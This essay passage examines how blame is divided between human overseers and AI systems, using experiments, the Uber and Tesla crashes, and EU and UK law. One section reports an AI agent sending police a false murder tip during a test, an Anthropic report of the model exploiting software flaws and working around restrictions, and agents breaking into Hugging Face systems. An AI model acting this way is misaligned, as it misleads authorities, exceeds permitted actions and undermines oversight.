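Machines got between 10 and 27 points less blame when they shared the driving with a person. People got about the same blame whether they drove alone, with another person or with a machine. The person therefore didn't get more blame to make up for the machine getting less. The two ratings for a person and a machine driving together add up to about 130, compared with 147 for two people and 136 for two machines.

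If a jury divided fault in proportion to the first study's ratings, someone who monitored a machine would bear 56 per cent of it, compared with 50 per cent for someone who monitored another person. The machine's operator would pay more in damages even though participants judged the operator's conduct no more harshly.

Awad and colleagues don't know why people blame a machine less than a person when the two share control. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine can't easily explain it. The effect seems to depend on a clear mistake. In a third study, 973 people judged crashes in which any choice would have killed someone, and the gap between person and machine shrank to between 3 and 5 points.

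### Replacing a colleague with an AI

The pattern is similar when the AI only advises. In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (2024), Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues gave each of 1,653 people in Germany one of 16 versions of a story about a patient's cancer screening. A doctor examined the scan with advice from either an AI or a colleague. The advice was right or wrong, and the doctor followed or overruled it. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6.

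| Average over all versions | Colleague advised | AI advised |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Adviser | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |

Participants assigned the AI about half as much responsibility as the colleague. They assigned the doctor slightly more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague, a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, estimated from the p-value and the sample size. These averages include correct diagnoses, for which responsibility means credit.

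Krügel and colleagues conclude that people assign less responsibility to humans when a medical team includes an AI. This is true of the total for all the humans involved. After a wrong diagnosis, that total was 13.70 when the doctor worked with an AI and 15.77 with a colleague. But the difference arises because the total counts a human colleague and not an AI, so it doesn't show that people held the doctor less responsible.

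When the doctor followed wrong advice from an AI, people also blamed the developers (3.56) and the hospital management (3.19), both more than the AI itself (2.72). This counts against Elish's argument that attention moves away from designers and managers. However, the questionnaire listed these parties, while a newspaper reader who sees only "doctor misses tumour" isn't prompted to consider them.

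### An AI assistant and a plain warning device

An AI's help seems to take some responsibility off a person, compared with acting alone. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) describes a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that speaks or vibrates the steering wheel, and it is switched either on or off. The cars crash in one version and don't in the other. The researchers analysed 746 people's answers, given on a scale from −100 to 100.

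After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was on (d = 0.54, or about half a standard deviation), and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Even with the assistant on, people rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, so the driver was blamed less but still held mainly responsible.

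People rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the cars crashed. With the assistant active, they rated the driver 43 points less responsible for avoiding the crash than when the driver avoided it unaided. Working with an AI could therefore put a driver at a disadvantage, because the driver would lose more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

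In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with a plain warning device. They conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and an AI, but not between a driver and a plain device. The evidence is good that people don't hold the device responsible, since its rating did not rise when it was on. The evidence that the device leaves the driver's responsibility unchanged is much weaker. People rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was on (d = 0.39), with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points. The researchers counted this as no effect because the p-value in their main statistical model was .156, but that type of model is meant for yes-or-no outcomes and tends to overstate the uncertainty in slider ratings. The difference between this drop and the 28-point drop with the AI could easily be due to chance, so people might hold a driver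 somewhat less responsible when any working device is on.

The 28 points would be 14 on a 100-point scale. Drivers in Awad and colleagues' second study received only 3 to 6 points less blame when driving with a machine than when driving alone. One possible reason is that those drivers made a mistake of their own, whereas a driver who relies on an assistant at a dark junction can partly attribute the mistake to the assistant.

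### Taking over at the last moment

Elish's argument is mainly about operators who had too little time or information to prevent the harm. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2021) tested such cases with 30 Americans eligible for jury service. Each read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI told the driver to take over and a crash followed. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the situation was and how long the driver had held the wheel. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI").

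The original group's average was 12.5. No report averaged as high as 28, even though in some of them the driver had taken over only moments before the crash. Two further groups of 30 averaged 12.5 when choosing between the driver and the AI's developers, and 15.4 when choosing between the driver and the company. Another 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and cause, with much the same result.

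Avery calls this tendency to blame the driver "fumble bias". Blaming the driver isn't always a bias, because in other reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more. The better evidence of bias is that people made so little allowance for drivers who were handed control late. These groups were very small, and everyone in them chose between only two parties to blame.

A second experiment replaced the driver with a judge, which brings it closer to Marta's job. All 130 participants read that a judge had set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, after advice from an AI or a human expert. The defendant couldn't pay and stayed in jail until the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Participants rated fault on the same kind of scale, with lower numbers meaning that the judge was more at fault. The average was 37.6 when an AI had advised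 the judge and 46.8 when a person had (d = 0.41). We can't tell from a single scale whether participants blamed the judge more or the AI less, but the car and cancer experiments, which used separate ratings, suggest that they mostly blamed the AI less.

Avery thinks that people look for someone capable of moral choice to blame. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and found parties with more moral capacity slightly more at fault. The German data fit this, since people who thought machines might become conscious gave the AI more responsibility. But moral capacity can't be the whole explanation, because a car that wrongly overrode its driver scored 84 and presumably had no more moral capacity than a car that shared a mistake.

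Part of the reason may be that people don't know how hard it is to catch a machine's errors. Avery gave half of another 80 people a note explaining that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Those who got the note averaged 49.4, close to an even split, compared with 38.3 for those who didn't (d = 0.48). The note was so direct that some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Still, the result suggests that an operator's lawyer should explain the research on monitoring rather than assume jurors know it.

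### Approving, vetoing and having no say

Outsiders seem to care whether the operator could have acted, and much less about what kind of control the operator had. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 260 people read about an AI that sorted hospital patients by urgency. The AI wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In one version, a nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions, in another the nurse intervened only when necessary, and in a third the AI acted without any human control.

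People held the nurse about equally responsible for failing to stop the decision and for authorising it. They held the nurse far less responsible when the AI acted alone, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Their ratings of the AI barely changed across the three versions. With about 87 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference between approval and veto smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, but the drop when the nurse had no say was much larger than that.

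The car experiments show the same drop in blame. Participants gave a blame rating of 70 to people who failed to override a machine and 33 to passengers in a car that drove itself. Even the 33 may not reflect real blame, because participants gave an ordinary car and its manufacturer 36 when only the human driver was at fault. Some participants may avoid the bottom of the scale whatever a party did.

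Felt responsibility followed a similar pattern in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, falling only when operators had one option left. Operators and outsiders may therefore both judge responsibility by whether the person had a choice, and give little weight to how much of the work the machine did. A bank that moves Marta from approval to veto shouldn't expect outsiders to blame her less, even if the new role leaves her 36 seconds for each file.

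A second experiment described in the abstract, with 520 people, varied the quality of the system. In the bad version, the AI did not reliably respond to the reasons that people would consider decisive, or nobody involved properly understood it. Participants assigned more responsibility to the hospital's IT staff and board when the system was bad, though the system's quality explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The worse system did not detectably reduce the responsibility they assigned to the nurse.

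This is some of the best support for the crumple-zone view, because it shows people ignoring a good excuse. The late handoffs in Avery's accident reports are similar. People seem to consider whether the person could have prevented the harm, but not whether the person had enough time or information to do so. If they simply blamed whoever was nearest to the machine, they would have blamed the nurse with no control and the driver whose car wrongly overrode him much more.

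### Does following the AI's advice protect the person?

Some legal scholars fear that public officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame. A judge who did this could point to the algorithm's score if the defendant reoffended, but it would work only if other people accepted the excuse.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested how people assign blame, using several versions of a story. In every version, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge follows, or prison, which the judge rejects.

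In two samples totalling 2,765 Americans, participants blamed a judge who had advice from an algorithm more than one who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale when the judge followed the advice and 6 per cent when the judge overruled it. Blame did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. The effects of advice were small (d = 0.16 to 0.28), and in a new sample of 1,423 people the increases were smaller still and no longer significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm's advice neither reduced nor increased the blame placed on the judge.

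Ozer and colleagues suggest that people see a judge who follows an algorithm as giving up a duty to judge. They calculate that this belief explains about 66 per cent of the extra blame for following the algorithm. But the amount it explains is small, only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the extra blame in that sample could have been due to chance.

The amount of blame depended more on who was assigning it than on the algorithm. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 per cent more blame than people with the least. A bank's auditors and risk managers probably trust its models more than the general public does, so Marta may be right to worry about how they would react if she overruled the model, even if a jury wouldn't mind.

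People seem to make some allowance for bad advice when the harm is less serious. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), real people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, to choose one option or the other. Then 633 Americans judged these participants and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three from the person punished, and a point was worth 4p.

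| Selfish choice after | Points spent on punishment | Money the person would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 | 65p |
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 | 52p |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 | 73p |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by 13 per cent. When someone followed selfish advice, the evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, 37.8 compared with 35.7 on a scale where 50 means an equal split. But whether an AI or a person had given the advice made no significant difference to the punishment they paid to impose.

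Several things may explain why bad advice helped these people but not the judge. A judge has a public duty to decide independently, and a death may make people less willing to accept excuses. Each of Leib and colleagues' evaluators also assessed all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which makes differences in the advice stand out, whereas each participant in the probation experiment saw only one version.

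The results for the doctor were closer to those for the judge. After a wrong diagnosis, people held the doctor about equally responsible for following an AI's bad advice and for overruling its good advice. When the advice came from a colleague, they held the doctor slightly more responsible for overruling good advice (5.23) than for following bad advice (4.97).

These figures give a rough check on the earlier example of defensive reliance. Marta expected blame of 3 for wrongly following the model and 10 for wrongly overruling it, so she had to be 77 per cent sure before she overruled it. If outsiders treated her like the selfish participants who had advice from an AI, the figures would be 4.33 and 6.03, and she would overrule the model once she was 6.03 / (4.33 + 6.03), or 58 per cent, sure. If they treated her like the judge or the doctor, the threshold would be about 50 per cent. The 58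 per cent is only an illustration, because an honest mistake over a loan is not the same as rejecting advice to be generous. But officers who follow the model mainly to protect themselves may overestimate how much this protects them, at least from the public.

### How a real dispute differs from a written scenario

In scenario experiments, researchers tell participants who made the mistake. In a real dispute, the parties usually disagree about this, and the company that built or ran the system often holds the records that could settle it. If Marta can't show that the model gave her a misleading reason for a loan, people may judge her as if it hadn't. These experiments can't measure that disadvantage, so they may underestimate how much blame operators get.

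Moving a slider also takes almost no effort, whereas jurors have to hear evidence from both sides and agree on a verdict. Discussion could correct an individual's first impression or strengthen it, and Avery acknowledges that groups may reach different conclusions from individuals. Ratings also don't determine who pays. An injured customer will probably sue the bank because it has money, even if everyone thinks Marta was the most careless person involved. The bank might then dismiss her, which is a heavier penalty than any in these experiments.

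The researchers also chose which parties to ask about in the questionnaires. Journalists choose which parties to mention and in what order, and Elish criticized those choices in the coverage of Flight 447. Researchers could test how much these choices affect blame by giving people versions of the same news report that mention the design fault in the first paragraph, in the last or not at all, then asking them who was to blame without offering a list.

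## How inquiries, courts and laws assign responsibility by role

Investigators, prosecutors and juries see far more evidence than survey respondents do, and their conclusions determine who pays and who gets a criminal record. Two fatal car crashes in the United States show how these groups have divided responsibility when a machine was driving and a person was supposed to watch it. In both cases the machine was the decider, because the car drove itself unless the driver stepped in.

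### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car followed a fixed route and did all the driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timeline below.

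| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, so that Herzberg is in plain view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
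| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay was meant to prevent hard braking at false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. When testers later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, it either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

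Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

According to the agency's braking tests, the car could have stopped in time only if full braking began at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The software registered the emergency 0.9 seconds too late. Vasquez was formally the car's backup, but she was the only real protection for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a road.

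The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings.

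The human-factors consultant Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He thinks loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips round the test route, and finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named the driver as the cause and the company as only a contributor. The rest of the NTSB's report is less one-sided. Only two of its 19 findings are about Vasquez's conduct, while seven criticise Uber's, and all six recommendations are addressed to Uber, regulators or an association of regulators. The NTSB also states that it doesn't assign blame, but a "probable cause" is easy to quote in a headline, and most people will probably read it as a verdict.

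Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In March 2019, a county attorney announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash. Because of the plea and the settlement, no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

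The case supports part of Elish's argument, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. But Vasquez was not a clear example of a moral crumple zone on the four-question test. She had control, a clear view of the road and enough time, but her attention lapsed, as Uber had good reason to expect. Blaming her also did little to protect the technology, because Uber had to stop its tests for nine months and redesign the system. It also put a second person back in the car.

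### The Tesla verdict in Florida

The second case reached a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but Tesla required the driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

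Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The company's lawyers said he had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers because the system could do much less than the name implied. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake.

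In August 2025, the jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent (Claims Journal, 2026). They set compensation at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of this. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The driver, McGee, took two-thirds of the fault, and the manufacturer faced a bill of $243 million. Both facts matter for the crumple-zone view. McGee's share is larger than the 56 per cent implied by the blame ratings for people who monitored a machine in Awad and colleagues' first study. But he had also pressed the accelerator, so the higher figure doesn't show that juries are harsher than survey participants. The manufacturer's third is also a large share, given that it had denied any fault.

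Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records that a coalition of business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The coalition opposes any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

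In another brief, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is close to the mechanism Elish describes, in which the operator's fault protects the company. The argument has an obvious weakness, because punitive damages punish a company for its own conduct. If Tesla misled its customers, a driver's carelessness doesn't excuse it. The appeals court may still decide that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to justify punitive damages.

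Florida's legislature also considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee on 13 March 2026, Electrek reports. The arguments for the bill overlapped with those the state attorney general's office made to the appeals court.

One verdict isn't enough to show how juries usually decide, and in 2023 two California juries decided for Tesla in trials over Autopilot crashes. Jurors in the first trial told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned that the car didn't drive itself, and they blamed the driver's distraction. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had never agreed to any warning, which probably made it harder for Tesla to rely on one.

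### A false police tip with no operator

An AI agent can also act when nobody is watching, leaving no operator to blame. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website that passes information to the Philadelphia police. It was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the message began, "I may have information regarding this case," then described a sighting near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the website gave no description of a suspect that anyone could have matched.

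Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that.

The Philadelphia police held Anthropic responsible. Their statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They also said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The headlines named the company and its model, but none of these reports named an employee, even though somebody must have written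 the instructions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's fake murder tip to police with other cases in which it submitted sensitive forms, exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal tests and began changing Claude's training. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that after Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI firms must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

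Blame was easy to assign because Anthropic had built the model, written its instructions and run the test. If a bank's agent had done the same thing using a model from one company and software from another, each firm could have blamed the others. The harm was also slight. If detectives had spent weeks on the tip or arrested someone because of it, people would have had more reason to ask which employee was at fault.

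The police criticised Anthropic for its safeguards and its slow detection, both of which it controlled, so they didn't need to settle who was responsible for the model's choice of words, the question that worries Matthias. Criminal law leaves more of a gap. In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour to pretend to give police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. A person who sent the same tip could face charges, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about it, and courts don't treat software as capable of committing crimes.

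Worse incidents may test the law further. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for an AI that acts on its own an untested legal question. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that existing law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The false tip falls somewhere between the two, because Anthropic had delegated the task but had not foreseen how it would be done.

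### When a score counts as the decision

In European data protection law, a person's rights depend on whether a machine advised or decided. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

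Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the bank can't avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing just by having Marta sign every refusal. Human involvement must be meaningful, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

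The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The court considered the role in practice rather than the formal role, much as Lee and colleagues did when they classed some advisory systems as managers. Suppose Marta's bank buys its scores from an agency, and she refuses every applicant below a set cutoff. Her causal share of the decisions is zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, and the agency has probably made an automated decision under Article 22, even though she signs the letters. If she overruled the score on one file in ten after reading the documents, it would be less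 clear whether Article 22 applied to the agency, because the court set no threshold.

Article 22 is designed to protect the applicant, not the officer, so it doesn't stop the bank from disciplining Marta over a score she couldn't check. It may encourage the bank to give her more say, since the rule doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. But a bank can easily document a review that achieves very little.

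### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems whether they advise or decide. The category includes models that assess people's creditworthiness, so it covers Marta's model in every role, even if the model only reviews her finished decisions. The Act exempts some systems that look for deviations from earlier decision patterns, but not those that profile individuals, as credit models do.

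Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Skitka's flight crews, who shared a screen and a task, show why the checks need to be separate. Even separate checks may not help much if each person expects the other to do the work and nobody reviews each person's results.

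Article 26 of the Act sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties.

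These duties were due to apply to credit models and most other high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Articles 14 and 26 put the legal duty on companies, which partly addresses Elish's concern. But they mostly require companies to create the conditions for good oversight, not to show that it works. A bank could train Marta, give her a stop button and warn her about automation bias, and she might still miss most of the model's errors. The results from Bahner's team give little reason to expect the warning to help much.

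The AI Act also doesn't settle who compensates the victim. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the financial loss someone suffers when a model wrongly rejects their loan application.

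### Taking liability off the person in the seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the roles most clearly. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it is safe enough, a standard the Act ties to careful and competent human drivers.

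Under the 2024 Act, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised car drives itself. Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. For injuries, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

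The Act removes the position that caused trouble in Tempe, where a person had nothing to do except watch and was criminally responsible for failing to watch. But it would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Both had to monitor their cars so they could intervene immediately, so neither car would have counted as driving itself. A manufacturer can keep the legal risk on drivers by continuing to require supervision and not seeking authorisation. The Act limits this a little by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in terms likely to make people think it can drive itself, as the plaintiffs said the word "Autopilot" did.

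Responsibility also returns to the person after a handover. The car can issue a "transition demand", and once the allowed time runs out, the user-in-charge is liable for the driving again. This is reasonable if the period is generous, but if it is only just long enough for someone to look up from a film, that person will again become a moral crumple zone. Avery's participants made very little allowance for drivers who had taken over moments before a crash, and a jury might do the same.

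### Three remedies in dispute

Under these laws and cases, an organisation like Marta's bank has three broad choices. It can give her real authority over the final decision, prove that her oversight works before relying on it, or stop asking her to oversee the model and stop holding her responsible for its mistakes.

According to Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a real final say requires overseers to have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two correspond to control and information in the four-question test. The last two concern the overseer's own state, and a tired or frightened officer may struggle to maintain them even with every document in front of her. In practice, Marta would need the power to reverse refusals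 as well as grants, six minutes per file instead of 36 seconds, and the freedom to disagree without a supervisor's countersignature.

The best reason to give overseers better conditions is that people can catch problems a system's designers did not plan for. Uber's software had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but an attentive driver would have understood at once what the pedestrian was doing. Better conditions also make it fairer to blame an overseer who then neglects the job.

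The main objection is that time and authority don't guarantee attention. Cymek's students took their time over the circuit boards and still overlooked defects, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were free to reject. Sterz and colleagues could reply that these people lacked some of the conditions for effective oversight, perhaps self-control or a strong intention to find errors. That may be true, but those conditions are the hardest for an employer to supply. If the oversight fails anyway, the bank's records of training and generous time limits become evidence against Marta.

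In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee public agencies' algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies make it seem acceptable to use flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

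This usefully puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which can run tests, and does so before anyone gets hurt. Marta's bank could plant 50 wrong decisions among her files. If she caught 40, her true detection rate would plausibly lie between about 67 and 89 per cent. If she caught seven, the bank would know that her signature gave applicants very little protection, which an accident inquiry would otherwise discover years later.

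The best argument against Green's proposal is that it may hold the new arrangement to a higher standard than the old one. Suppose loan officers working alone get 10 per cent of files wrong and the model gets 4 per cent wrong. If the bank has to wait until it can prove that Marta catches the model's errors, applicants will suffer more mistakes in the meantime. In Green's first stage, an agency could present the lower error rate as part of its justification, but it would still need evidence that the oversight works. Test results can also go out of date. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, so one good result in January is weak evidence of how well Marta will catch errors on a Friday afternoon in June.

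The third remedy is to let the system decide and make the firm that deploys it pay for the harm. This suits tasks where the human check adds almost nothing, as in Anthropic's test, and it ends the practice of employing someone mainly to take the blame. It also puts the cost on those who can do most to prevent the harm. In the earlier example, where the model was wrong 0.4 per cent of the time, a check cost the bank 4 and saved it only 3.2. If the bank also had to compensate applicants, the saving could reach 6.4, and the bank would have good reason to pay for checks or find a cheaper way to reduce errors.

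The incentive depends on victims making successful claims. With these numbers, the bank would have to pay for at least a quarter of the applicants' losses before checking became worthwhile. A pedestrian's family knows that a car hit her, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a model may never learn of the mistake. Fines could make up part of the shortfall in claims if the regulator finds the errors. The deploying firm may also be unable to fix a model it bought, unless its contract lets it pass the cost back to the developer.

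If a bank removes the operator, nobody on its staff might still feel a duty to ask whether a refusal was fair. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, taking away people's choice made them faster and more accurate but also made them feel less responsible. Liability gives the bank as a whole a reason to care whether refusals are fair, but applicants deal with individuals. Under Article 22, many applicants could still demand that a person review their case. The reviewer would need the documents, enough time and the power to overturn the model's decision, so the bank would have to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for appeals even if it dropped them for ordinary files.
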